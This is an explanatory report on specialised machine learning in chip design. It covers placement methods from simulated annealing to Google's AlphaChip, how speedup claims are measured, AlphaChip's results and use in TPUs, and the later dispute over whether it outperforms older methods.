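# Narrow AI as a research accelerator: specialised machine learning in chip design and other engineering

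## How a chip is designed and what it means to speed the work up

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that can do only one kind of task. For example, a program that arranges the parts of a computer chip may do that job faster than an engineer, but it cannot summarise a letter or write a web page. Since 2020, researchers and companies have built such systems for many engineering jobs, including laying out chips, designing the circuits that add numbers and predicting how air flows around a vehicle, and they often report large gains in speed. Chip design is a good place to study those gains because the work divides into well-defined stages and AI itself runs on chips.

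A modern chip holds billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do its computing. Apple's A17 has 183 million per square millimetre, according to *How a chip is designed*. Instead of drawing each transistor, engineers write a description of what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) programs, or design software, turn it into a layout that a factory can make. The whole job takes years, so the designers of an AI chip have to guess what AI models will look like two to five years ahead (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

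### From specification to silicon

An 8-bit counter is small enough to follow through every stage. It counts the ticks of a clock from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0.

People write the specification. For the counter, a sentence or two is enough to state how high it counts, what resets it and how fast the clock runs. For a large chip, the planners decide the number of processor cores, the clock frequency and the power budget, which can take months. They also choose a manufacturer early, because each factory has its own rules about what it can make.

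Engineers then write the design as code at the register-transfer level (RTL). RTL code describes which values a circuit stores and how it computes the next ones at each tick of the clock. The counter takes only a few lines of code, which set the stored number to 0 if the reset signal is on and otherwise add 1. The code for a large chip can take a team many months to write, even though companies license some portions ready-made.

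Verification overlaps with writing the RTL. Engineers devise tests and run them in a simulator to check that the RTL behaves as specified. A simulator can put the counter through all 256 of its states in an instant, but testing every state soon becomes impossible as circuits grow, because 64 bits of storage already allow about 18 billion billion states. Engineers therefore have to choose which situations to test, and they back the tests with mathematical proofs where they can. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chips and on reprogrammable circuits, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule.

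Design software does most of the next stage, logic synthesis, while the engineer sets the targets and studies the results. Synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Most of the components are standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that all have the same height. According to *AutoEDA* (2025), the software converts the code into a generic network of gates, reworks the network to cut delay, and then matches the result to cells in the factory's library. *How a chip is designed* includes the netlist of an 8-bit counter. One line specifies a storage cell from the library, labels it as bit 0 of the count, and lists the wires that connect to it, including the clock and the reset signal. Seven more storage cells hold the other bits, and logic gates compute the next number. Synthesis takes seconds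 for a counter and can take hours for a large circuit.

Even a counter involves a trade-off. Its top bit changes only when all seven bits below it are 1, and the circuit has to detect this before the next tick. A chain of gates that passes the signal from bit to bit is small but slow, and adding gates that work in parallel makes it faster but takes more space and power. Engineers judge a circuit by its power, performance and area (PPA), and improving one often makes another worse.

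Placement decides where each component goes on the chip. A signal between connected components that sit far apart arrives later and uses more power, and a layout cannot be wired if too many wires have to cross the same spot. Software places the counter's cells in seconds, but larger circuits also contain macros, which are large pre-designed components, usually memories. Engineers split a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*), and a single block may hold a hundred macros or more. Ariane, an open-source processor often used as a test case, has 133 macros and roughly 100,000 standard cells in the version that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025) used in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*.

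Estimates of how long placement takes differ widely. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that human designers iterate for months, waiting up to 72 hours each time for the software to evaluate a layout. In a 2020 paper, they had estimated several weeks for each block. The human experts in the study by Cheng and colleagues needed less than 12 hours for each design. Part of the gap probably arises because the months include repeated evaluations and requests to the RTL engineers to change their code, whereas the 12 hours cover one set of macro positions for a public test circuit.

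The software completes the layout in two more steps. It builds the branching network that carries the clock signal to every storage cell (eight in the counter, hundreds of thousands in a big block), then routes the metal wires that connect everything else. If engineers find that a signal arrives too late, they may move some macros, change the targets or send the problem back to whoever wrote the RTL. They often repeat placement and routing many times, as *VeriLoC* (2025) notes. On large designs, these loops cause weeks of delay, according to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026).

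Before the factory makes the chip, programs check the layout. One compares its shapes with the factory's thousands of design rules. Another checks that the layout contains the same circuit as the netlist. A timing analysis looks for signals that would arrive late, and an equivalence check tests whether the circuit still computes the same function as before the software transformed it. These checks are quick for the counter, but on a large chip they can force the engineers to go back to placement yet again.

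Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the manufacturer as a file of geometric shapes. (The name dates from when the file travelled on magnetic tape.) The factory then makes photomasks, the stencils it uses to print each layer of the chip, and from that point corrections are very expensive. Manufacturing usually adds months. *HyperCroc* (2026) describes a small open-source chip with tape-out planned for March 2026 and tests of the finished silicon planned for later that year.

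Student projects show how quickly a chip can reach tape-out. *Croc* (Sauter and colleagues, 2025) reports that two students took a small microcontroller to tape-out in eight weeks. *Croc* (2026) describes a later course on the same platform, in which 65 students completed 33 projects; 30 of these produced layouts fit for manufacture, and the organisers had five of them made. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a spring 2026 course at the Technical University of Denmark, in which twenty students designed a chip of 10 square millimetres and submitted it in May. All of these teams used free software; *Digital Flow* lists an open-source program for every stage from simulation to the final file. They also used ready-made designs and an old manufacturing process, so their schedules are a poor guide to how long a commercial processor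 takes. They do suggest that layout need not take long when the performance targets are modest. The extra months in longer projects go into improving PPA and making sure that a complicated design is correct.

### Why some stages suit a narrow system

Placement has more possible answers than any computer could try. Mirhoseini and colleagues in 2020 divided each block into a grid that averaged 30 rows and 30 columns, or 900 squares. Suppose a block has 100 macros and each goes onto its own square. The first macro has 900 possible positions, the second 899, and so on down to 801 for the last. Multiplied together, these come to

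900 × 899 × … × 801 = 900!/800! ≈ 10^293.

A computer that had tested a billion arrangements every second since the universe began would have finished fewer than 10^27. The total number of arrangements is only a rough estimate, because real macros cover several squares and would overlap in many of these arrangements, and because the calculation leaves out the standard cells. For Ariane's 133 macros, the same calculation gives about 10^388 arrangements, more than the 10^360 states that Mirhoseini and colleagues cite for the board game Go.

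Engineers and programs can therefore examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and they need to choose well which ones to examine. Older software also searches this way. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes and accepts fewer and fewer of those that make the layout worse as it runs. A learned system is designed to choose better by using what it learned from earlier layouts.

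A machine learning system needs a score to learn from, and chip design is unusually well suited to this because software can compute wire length, signal delay and power. But a full evaluation takes many hours, and training needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations would occupy one machine for more than a century. Developers therefore use a proxy cost, which is a quick estimate of a layout's quality. The system learns to produce layouts that score well on this estimate, which may not match their actual quality.

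Mistakes also do little harm if someone catches them before tape-out. If a learned program proposes an absurd layout, the design-rule check will reject it, and only some computer time is lost. Similarly, an equivalence check can catch a rewritten piece of logic that no longer computes the right function. Few people would use an unreliable program in chip design without such checks.

These checks compare the layout only with the rules and the RTL, so if the RTL is wrong, a layout can pass them and still reproduce the error. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the company's account of its own survey, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first manufactured version worked, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Many respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, so the rate for simpler chips may well be higher. Even so, verification lets many errors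 through. Specification suits a narrow system even less, because no program can compute whether a chip with eight cores will make a better product than one with six. Synthesis, placement and routing suit one much better, because the goal is a number and the checks are strict.

### Narrow and general-purpose AI

Google's 2020 placement system learned from chip blocks and can only produce positions on a grid. A general-purpose model learns from a vast range of text and code, and the same model can translate a novel, write software or edit a circuit. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had optimised circuits in its own Jalapeño chip and improved the designs of several processor cores.

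A system can be narrow in its training, in its task or in both. The placement system is narrow in both. A general-purpose model inside a program that lets it edit only RTL has a narrow task but broad training. A language model trained only on circuit code has narrow training, but it might write code, explain it and look for errors in it. Commercial products can be harder to classify. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reports on a planned specialised model that will operate design software. Its task is narrow, but its name alone does not show how much general ability it has.

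Even within chip layout, narrowly trained models often fail on designs or manufacturing processes that differ from those in their training data. Chen and colleagues list this poor generalisation among the main obstacles to using AI for the job. A placement program that does well on one company's AI chips may therefore do badly on another company's phone processor.

### Four meanings of "speedup"

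Claims about faster engineering often run together four quantities. Invented examples make the differences plain:

- Step speedup is how many times faster one task gets done. A placement that took ten days now takes one, a step speedup of 10.
- Better quality at equal time means that the task takes as long as before but the result improves. Both methods need one day, and the new layout uses 4% less power.
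- Labour saved is the human work that a tool replaces. The program still runs for ten days, but no engineer has to attend to it, which frees 80 hours of someone's time.
- Project speedup is how many times faster the whole project finishes. A chip that would have reached tape-out in 100 weeks gets there in 98, a project speedup of about 1.02.

The abstract of the 2021 paper by Mirhoseini and colleagues makes several of these claims. It reports a step speedup, from months to "under six hours", and layouts "superior or comparable" in quality to human ones. It also says the method might save "thousands of hours" of labour for each new chip generation. It gives no figure for how much sooner a chip reached tape-out.

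A step speedup also means little without its baseline, the older method or human result it is compared with. Six hours is 84 times as fast as three weeks, but only twice as fast as 12 hours. It also matters whether the hours are a person's or a machine's, since three weeks on the calendar may include only a few days of human work and a lot of waiting for software.

One kind of gain can sometimes turn into another. A team with a better placement tool can stop as soon as the layout meets its targets, saving time instead of improving quality. Engineers freed from placement can help with verification. Project speedup is the hardest of the four gains to demonstrate, because a company rarely designs the same chip both with and without the new tool. The speedup depends on how much of the schedule the step occupied and on what other work was happening at the same time. If a team places twelve blocks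 in parallel and a new tool halves the time for eleven of them, the chip still cannot go to the factory until the twelfth is ready.

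## To 2021: from simulated annealing to Google's learned chip placement

Programs were placing chip components for decades before anyone built one that could learn from its earlier layouts. In a 2021 commentary quoted in The Stack's *AI outperforms humans in chip design breakthrough*, Andrew Kahng of the University of California San Diego wrote that researchers had studied the problem for at least six decades. Google's system, published in 2020 and 2021 and named AlphaChip in 2024, borrows several parts from the older programs, which also serve as most of the baselines for its results.

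### Estimating wire length

A placement program needs to know how long the wires in a layout will be, but routing them all to find out takes far too long. Nearly every program uses an estimate instead, the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). It deals with one net at a time, a net being a group of pins that share a signal. The program draws the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the pins, then adds the rectangle's width to its height:

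HPWL = (x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)

Suppose a net has pins at (2, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 8). The x values run from 2 to 6 and the y values from 1 to 8, so HPWL = 4 + 7 = 11. For three pins, the estimate is exact if wires run only horizontally and vertically. Here the shortest wiring meets at (3, 4), with branches of length 4, 3 and 4. A fourth pin at (5, 3) would lie inside the rectangle, so HPWL would stay at 11, but the shortest wiring would grow to 12.

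The estimate therefore tends to be too low for nets with many pins, and Mirhoseini and colleagues multiply it by a factor that grows with the size of the net. Their formula also adds 1 to the width and 1 to the height, which brings the estimate for the three-pin net to 13. Adding up the estimates for all the nets gives the wirelength of the whole layout. HPWL doesn't measure crowding, so a layout with a low total may still have too many wires in one place.

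### Simulated annealing

The first placement programs split the netlist into parts with as few wires as possible between them, gave each part its own region of the chip, and then split the parts again. This was fast, but a bad early split could ruin the rest of the placement.

In the 1980s simulated annealing overtook this approach. According to Kahng, chip placement was one of the problems that motivated its invention. The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets the atoms in hot metal settle into an orderly crystal. The program starts with some layout and makes a random change, such as swapping two macros, shifting one to a neighbouring position or flipping it over. It then works out Δ, the change in cost. If the cost has fallen or stayed the same, it keeps the change. If the cost has risen, it keeps the change with probability

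exp(−Δ/T),

where T is a number called the temperature, which falls as the program runs.

Suppose a swap makes the wires 3 units longer. At T = 10 the program accepts it with probability exp(−0.3), or about 74%. At T = 1 the probability is about 5%, and at T = 0.1 it is less than one in a trillion. The program therefore accepts almost any swap early in the run and almost only improvements by the end. Accepting worse layouts early on is useful because a large memory may be in the wrong corner, and if every small move towards the right one makes the layout temporarily worse, a program that accepted only improvements would leave it there.

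Annealing works with any measure of layout quality that a computer can calculate, and it can produce very good layouts. But it needs a huge number of trials, and because each trial starts from the result of the last, the work is hard to share among processors. Mirhoseini and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that circuits had become too large for annealing by the 1990s.

### Components as electric charges

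Analytical placers move all the components at once. They calculate which way each component should move to shorten the wires fastest, shift everything slightly, and repeat.

This requires a cost that changes smoothly, which HPWL does not. In the three-pin example, the right-hand edge of the rectangle depends only on the pin at x = 6, and moving either of the others a little has no effect on it. Some placers therefore replace the largest x value with

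γ ln(e^(x₁/γ) + e^(x₂/γ) + e^(x₃/γ)),

where γ sets the amount of smoothing. With γ = 1 and x values of 2, 6 and 3, this gives 6.07 instead of 6, and every pin now has some influence on the result.

There is another difficulty. The way to make wires as short as possible is to pile every component onto the same spot, so the placer also needs something to push them apart. A placer called ePlace treats each component as a positively charged particle whose charge is proportional to its area. Components repel one another, large ones most strongly, while the wires pull connected components together. The placer looks for positions that minimise

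wirelength + λ × density penalty,

where the density penalty is the electrical energy of the charges and λ sets the strength of the repulsion. RePlAce, a 2019 program from Kahng's group, refined ePlace by adjusting the repulsion separately in each small region of the chip. It was the academic state of the art when Google built its system, and it placed a TPU block in under an hour on one ordinary processor. (TPUs, or tensor processing units, are Google's own AI chips.)

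DREAMPlace, which Yibo Lin and colleagues published in 2019, made this kind of placer much faster. As *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021) explains, analytical placement has the same mathematical form as training a neural network. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its error, and placement adjusts the components' positions to reduce wirelength. Lin's team could therefore write their placer in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning package, and run it on graphics processors.

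The project page for *DREAMPlace* reports a speedup of more than 30 times over RePlAce on a set of contest circuits from 2005. This figure covers global placement, which finds approximate positions, and legalisation, which removes the overlaps. The abstract of the later journal version reports a speedup of around 40 times in global placement, with no loss of quality. Much of the speedup comes from the hardware, because DREAMPlace ran on a graphics processor and RePlAce ran on ordinary processors. Although DREAMPlace uses deep-learning software, it learns nothing from one chip that it could use on the next.

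### How AlphaChip places a block

Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a program that would improve with practice, as human designers do. They used reinforcement learning because nobody knows what the best layouts are, so the program could not be trained to copy them. They treated placement as a game in which the program puts down one macro per turn and receives a score at the end.

A block may contain millions of standard cells. To make the problem smaller, an existing program called hMETIS first groups them into a few thousand clusters, trying to minimize the connections between clusters. AlphaChip then divides the block into a grid of at most 128 rows and 128 columns, choosing the dimensions that waste the least space. It places the macros from largest to smallest, so that there is still room for the big ones.

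Before each turn, a graph neural network turns the netlist into numbers that the rest of the system can use. Each macro or cluster starts with a list of 32 numbers, calculated from its type, size and position. The network then repeats two operations:

- For each connection, it takes the 32 numbers from each end, plus one for the strength of the connection, and computes 32 new numbers from these 65.
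- For each macro or cluster, it replaces the old list with the average of the lists for all its connections.

After one round, the numbers for a memory contain information about its immediate neighbours, and after two rounds about its neighbours' neighbours. The strength of a connection starts at 1, halves with each storage element the signal passes through, and is zero beyond four elements. Mirhoseini and colleagues noticed that AlphaChip tended to put macros on the same signal path close together. They suggest this is because such macros end up with similar numbers.

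A second network, the policy network, takes these numbers and gives every square of the grid a probability. AlphaChip rules out any square where the macro would overlap another or push the density above a limit of 0.6. It then picks at random from the remaining squares according to their probabilities, so it usually chooses a promising square but sometimes tries a less promising one.

Once all the macros are in place, a simpler program places the clusters of standard cells. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls two components together, pushes overlapping components apart, and moves everything a short distance at a time. This force-directed method is a much older relative of RePlAce. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) recommends using DREAMPlace instead because it gives better results.

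AlphaChip receives its reward, the negative of the layout's proxy cost, only at this point. Meanwhile, a third network, the value network, has been predicting that reward. If it predicted −0.10 and the actual reward is −0.08, the training algorithm makes the choices behind that layout slightly more likely. The algorithm also limits how far the probabilities can shift in one update, so a single lucky layout cannot change them much.

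### The proxy cost

In the 2021 paper the reward is

R = −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density).

Wirelength is based on half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). To estimate congestion, the program draws a simple route for every net, calculates the share of each grid square's wiring capacity that the routes use, and averages that share over the most crowded 10% of squares. Density measures how full the squares are.

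AlphaChip's weights set how much extra wire is acceptable in exchange for less crowding. When Mirhoseini and colleagues raised the congestion weight on one block, congestion fell up to a point, but the wires got longer. The best compromise on that block was a weight of 0.1, ten times the one in their main experiments.

Google's released code has different weights again. TILOS's *Proxy Cost Computation in Circuit Training*, a description of that code by an American research institute, gives 1 for wirelength, 0.5 for congestion and 1 for density. Google engineers told the institute that they used 1, 0.5 and 0.5 internally. For one layout of the Ariane processor, the three costs were 0.0502, 0.985 and 0.756. With the weights in the code, the proxy cost is

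0.0502 + 0.5 × 0.985 + 1 × 0.756 ≈ 1.30,

and wirelength makes up about 4% of it. With the weights in the 2021 paper, it is

0.0502 + 0.01 × 0.985 + 0.01 × 0.756 ≈ 0.068,

and wirelength makes up about three-quarters. This comparison assumes that the paper scales its three terms in the same way as the code does. The shares also do not show how strongly each term steers the training, which depends on how much it varies from layout to layout. Still, anyone trying to reproduce AlphaChip has to decide which weights to use, and the choice could change the layouts considerably.

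### Practice on earlier blocks

Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the graph network separately, to predict the wirelength and congestion of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks. They had saved these layouts at many points during the training of an early version of the system, so the quality ranged from terrible to good. They then removed the part of the network that made the final prediction and used the rest to turn netlists into input for the policy network.

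Google then pre-trained AlphaChip by having it place up to 20 different blocks, including memory controllers, computing cores and on-chip network components. Pre-training on all 20 took 48 hours.

AlphaChip can then place a new block in less than a second. For a better layout, Google fine-tunes it by continuing its training for some hours on that block alone. AlphaChip places the block repeatedly, and its weights adapt to the block's netlist. Training stops early if two hours pass without an improvement of at least 0.5%.

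On Ariane, the pre-trained system settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one that started from scratch. In another test, 12 hours of fine-tuning produced layouts that scored better across the blocks than those from 24 hours of training from scratch. A system pre-trained on 20 blocks did better than one pre-trained on five, which did better than one pre-trained on two. With only two blocks, the system soon began to memorise them and got worse at placing others.

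The layouts show that AlphaChip learned during pre-training to put macros near the edges of the block and leave the middle open for standard cells, as Goldie and Mirhoseini described in 2020. Without pre-training, it has to learn this arrangement again on every block.

These experiments measured success by proxy cost. They show that AlphaChip got better at reducing that cost, but it would take a separate test to show whether the finished circuits were better.

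### The results published in 2021

For that test, Mirhoseini and colleagues used five TPU blocks that had not been used in pre-training. Each had up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. They compared AlphaChip's layout of each block with RePlAce's and with the one Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. For AlphaChip and RePlAce, the team fixed the macros in place, then used a commercial program to position the standard cells and measure the result. The engineers supplied the figures for their own layouts, possibly from a slightly different version of that program.

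The worst delay in this table is how late the slowest signal arrives, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Lower is better throughout.

| Block | Worst delay: RePlAce | Worst delay: engineers | Worst delay: AlphaChip | Wire (m): RePlAce | Wire (m): engineers | Wire (m): AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | 136 | 84 | 52.14 | 51.12 | 51.29 |
| 2 | 97 | 75 | 59 | 61.07 | 62.92 | 59.11 |
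| 3 | 193 | 18 | 11 | 18.84 | 20.74 | 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 52 | 27.37 | 29.16 | 28.50 |
| 5 | 156 | 107 | 68 | 31.83 | 37.99 | 36.59 |

AlphaChip's layouts had the smallest worst delay on all five blocks. Compared with the engineers' layouts, they used 2% to 6% less wire on three blocks and very slightly more on the other two. They used 3% to 12% less power on three blocks and up to 2% more on the other two. Area was almost the same except on block 2, where AlphaChip's layout was 16% smaller.

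The paper's abstract describes these layouts as superior or comparable to human ones "in all key metrics". This is fair for area, power and wirelength, but less so for total delay, which is the summed lateness of all signals that miss their target. The engineers' layouts had less total delay on blocks 2, 3 and 5. On block 2, their total was 98 nanoseconds and AlphaChip's was 170. Mirhoseini and colleagues nevertheless judged all of AlphaChip's and the engineers' layouts good enough to go on to the next stage.

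RePlAce's layouts often had short wires, and on block 5 it used 13% less wire than AlphaChip. But a layout is unusable if its worst delay is well above 150 picoseconds or its congestion exceeds 1%, which ruled out RePlAce's layouts for blocks 1, 2 and 3. On block 4 it did about as well as the engineers. The team ran RePlAce mostly on its default settings and without its option for reducing delay, so a specialist might have got better results.

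Google's researchers also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing. They ran 80 versions of the annealing program for 18 hours each, with various temperatures and random starting points, and kept the best result for each block. On average, annealing's wirelength was 14.4% higher than AlphaChip's and its congestion 24.1% higher, although annealing used more computing. These are proxy measurements, so they do not show how the finished blocks would have compared. Other researchers, including Cheng and colleagues, later disputed whether AlphaChip beats well-tuned older methods.

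Google had also run a larger comparison in May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues described four years later. It covered 20 TPU blocks and included two leading commercial placers. The engineer in charge of each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements instead of proxy costs, without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against the other it won 15, lost one and tied four. It produced the best layout most often, with human experts second. These were stronger opponents than RePlAce. Licence terms prevented Google from publishing the comparison in detail, so the size of AlphaChip's advantage is unknown.

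### What the six hours include

Fine-tuning on one new block took at most six hours, and many runs finished sooner. AlphaChip used 16 machines in parallel, each with one graphics processor and ten ordinary processors, so a full six-hour run took 96 machine-hours.

The six hours of fine-tuning do not include pre-training or the 10,000 practice layouts for the graph network. Pre-training occupied 20 machines for 48 hours, or 960 machine-hours, as much as ten full runs of fine-tuning. Divided among the five test blocks, this adds 192 machine-hours to each, twice as many as fine-tuning takes, but divided among 25 blocks it would add only 38. A company that places many similar blocks therefore gets much more from pre-training than one that designs a single chip.

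The six hours also exclude the work before and after macro placement. Engineers first had to write the RTL and synthesise the netlist, and commercial software afterwards had to place the standard cells and evaluate the layout. When Google used AlphaChip for a real TPU, it added a finishing step that used simulated annealing to flip macros into better orientations. This shortened the wires by about 1% and brought the average for the whole run to eight hours. Google later replaced the annealing with a simpler search that takes a few minutes. After placement, the blocks went to an outside company, which built the clock network and routed the wires in detail.

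Dividing the human designers' "months" by six hours exaggerates how much faster AlphaChip is at the same task, because those months include repeated evaluations and changes to the RTL. AlphaChip may well have removed many of those evaluations, though. It is slower than RePlAce, taking six hours on 16 machines compared with less than one hour on a single processor, but more of its layouts were usable.

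### AlphaChip in Google's chips

Google began using the system almost at once. The preprint appeared in April 2020, and by August ten AlphaChip layouts had taped out in a chip called TPU v5e, according to Goldie and colleagues. They add that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the usual measures. The figures they give for later chips show its use growing:

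| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion (general-purpose processor) | March 2024 | 7 |

The TPU dates are when the chips taped out, and the Axion date is when Google adopted the layouts. In their 2022 talk *An Open-Source Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Chip Placement*, Mirhoseini and Goldie also listed Pixel phones among the products that used AlphaChip.

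In September 2024 Google published an addendum to the 2021 paper, named the system AlphaChip, and released a pre-trained version for others to use. Google DeepMind's accompanying blog post, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, compares the wirelength of AlphaChip's layouts with that of the TPU engineers' layouts. The news site The Decoder reported that AlphaChip's wirelength was 3.2% shorter on the ten blocks it placed in TPU v5e and 6.2% shorter on the 25 it placed in Trillium.

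These percentages apply only to the blocks that AlphaChip placed. If those blocks contained half of a chip's wiring, a 6.2% reduction would shorten the wiring of the whole chip by about 3%. The effect on speed or power could be larger or smaller, because it depends on which wires got shorter. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* reports that people still did most of the layout work at Google and MediaTek.

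MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs phone chips, extended AlphaChip for its most advanced products. Tom's Hardware says these include its Dimensity phone processors. MediaTek says in a statement on the blog post that it combines the technique with the industry's existing methods, but it gives no figures for time or quality. Its use of AlphaChip still shows that the approach can work outside Google and on chips other than AI accelerators.

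Google has said less about how much sooner its chips were ready. The blog post says that AlphaChip speeds up the design cycle but gives no number. Mirhoseini and Goldie made the most specific statement in a 2022 talk, which credits AlphaChip with "saving weeks of design time" on TPUs and Pixel phones. The talk does not explain whether the chips reached tape-out weeks earlier or the engineers on some blocks had weeks free for other work. Since a chip takes years to design, even reaching tape-out weeks earlier would speed up the project only modestly.

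Google continued to use AlphaChip after Trillium. In November 2025, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* (Marini, 2025) reported that AlphaChip had produced layouts for the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood, the seventh. Marini calls these layouts superior but does not give the number of blocks or the reduction in wirelength.

Less is documented about the eighth generation, which Google announced in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for training AI models and TPU 8i for running them. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat wrote that Google designed them in partnership with Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaChip, but he did not mention AlphaChip. This omission is only weak evidence that Google had stopped using it, because the announcement covers what the chips can do and contains little about how engineers laid them out.

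## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over whether learned placement beats older methods

Google's engineers judged AlphaChip's layouts good enough to manufacture, but an older program might have produced layouts just as good. Since 2022, critics have argued that simulated annealing, commercial software and human experts all do better than AlphaChip, and that the first two need far less computing. Google's researchers reply that the critics did not run AlphaChip properly.

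Several people in the dispute have a stake in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who wrote Google's main reply, were defending their own work. Kahng's group developed RePlAce, one of the placers Google had reported beating. Igor Markov was the harshest critic, and Goldie and colleagues say he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells chip design software. The measurements are therefore safer to rely on than either side's summary of them.

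### The challenges of 2022 and 2023

The first challenge came from inside Google. In 2022 a second group of its researchers, with some outside co-authors, wrote "Stronger Baselines", a manuscript arguing that the 2021 paper had compared AlphaChip with a poor version of simulated annealing. Their own version could rearrange macros in two more ways and started from a more sensible layout. They tested both methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from 2004, with the same computing resources for each.

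Markov, who co-wrote the manuscript, describes its results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, and in less time. On the public circuits, AlphaChip's wirelength was about 20% longer than the older methods'. Pre-training made little difference.

Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie and colleagues say that an independent committee at the company decided that the experiments did not support the conclusions, and that AlphaChip's developers supplied scripts that gave better results than the improved annealing. Google has not released the TPU blocks, so outsiders cannot check either account on them.

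The next challenge, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), used public designs to test the code that Google had released in January 2022. Cadence's commercial placer produced the best layouts overall, followed by annealing and then AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues point out that AlphaChip still beat RePlAce, which failed to produce any layout in two of the six main test cases.

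Markov combined the two studies in *The False Dawn*, a long critique he first posted in June 2023. He concluded that AlphaChip was slower and worse than the alternatives, and noted that no reinforcement learning method had finished in the top five of an open placement contest that year. He also alleged selective reporting in the 2021 paper and cited a lawsuit in which a dismissed Google employee alleged fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny the accusations. They quote a court declaration in which a Google investigator said the employee had admitted having no evidence of fraud.

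*Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, attached a warning to it in September 2023 and began an investigation. Kahng retracted the commentary he had written to accompany the paper. A year later the journal removed the warning and published the authors' addendum. Goldie and colleagues say that its editors had found little to correct. This outcome matters for the accusations of misconduct but does not show which program makes better layouts.

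### The objections and the replies

In their 2024 reply, Goldie and colleagues listed several ways the 2023 study differed from Google's own work. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the study with changes meant to address those differences. Their updated assessment describes the evidence as of November 2025. The table compares the three set-ups. The sizes in nanometres name manufacturing generations, and a smaller number means a newer process.

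| | Google, 2021 | Cheng and colleagues, 2023 | Cheng and colleagues, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, and one of their own |
| Programs collecting practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training on each design | Until progress stopped | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeats after failures |
| Process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

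Goldie and colleagues objected most strongly to the lack of pre-training. They compared the omission to testing a Go program that had never seen a game. Cheng's team replied that, according to Google's own instructions, training from scratch gave results at least as good as those in the paper. Google did not release a pre-trained model until August 2024.

When the team fine-tuned that model, the results partly supported Goldie and colleagues. On the 45 nm version of BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, fine-tuned AlphaChip used 31% less wire than AlphaChip trained from scratch. The 2023 study therefore probably understated what the system could do on large designs. However, annealing used 13% less wire than the fine-tuned version.

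Pre-training saved no time on the smaller Ariane, although an earlier Google study had found that reaching a good layout took five times as long without it. Cheng's team also pre-trained its own model on seven variants of Ariane, made by mirroring the design or shifting its outer connections. This model reached worse proxy costs than Google's model did. Pre-training on seven variants of a larger design failed to converge on good layouts.

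The updated study's computing set-up is much closer to Google's but does not match it. Cheng and colleagues justified their choices by citing Google's follow-up research, which recommended eight graphics processors and found that extra collecting programs speed up training without improving the final layout. They estimated that their system trained about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's recommended one, so they let it run longer.

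Goldie and colleagues had also examined training records for four blocks from the 2023 study and concluded that training had stopped too early on all of them. The new study doubled the number of rounds and restarted any run that failed. Even so, from-scratch training never converged on the 7 nm version of the largest design. On another design, only one of two runs with identical settings on the same machine converged.

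The updated study only partly addresses the objection about old technology. Goldie and colleagues explained that wires become congested at lower densities in newer processes, so the proxy cost may need different weights for older processes. The study added ASAP7, an open 7 nm process for academic research, and a 7 nm version of Ariane that Google had published. But Google's files lack the timing and layout information needed to measure that version's final PPA. The study therefore has no final PPA results for a commercial process newer than 12 nm.

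Each side also accused the other of withholding material. Communications of the ACM reported that the 2021 paper had promised its code "upon reasonable request". When Google released the code, two important parts came as compiled programs that others could run but not read. One calculated the proxy cost, and the other placed the clusters of standard cells. Cheng's team rebuilt both, and Goldie and colleagues warned that the rebuilt versions might contain errors. They also said they had asked Cheng's team more than ten times for the 45 nm netlists without receiving them.

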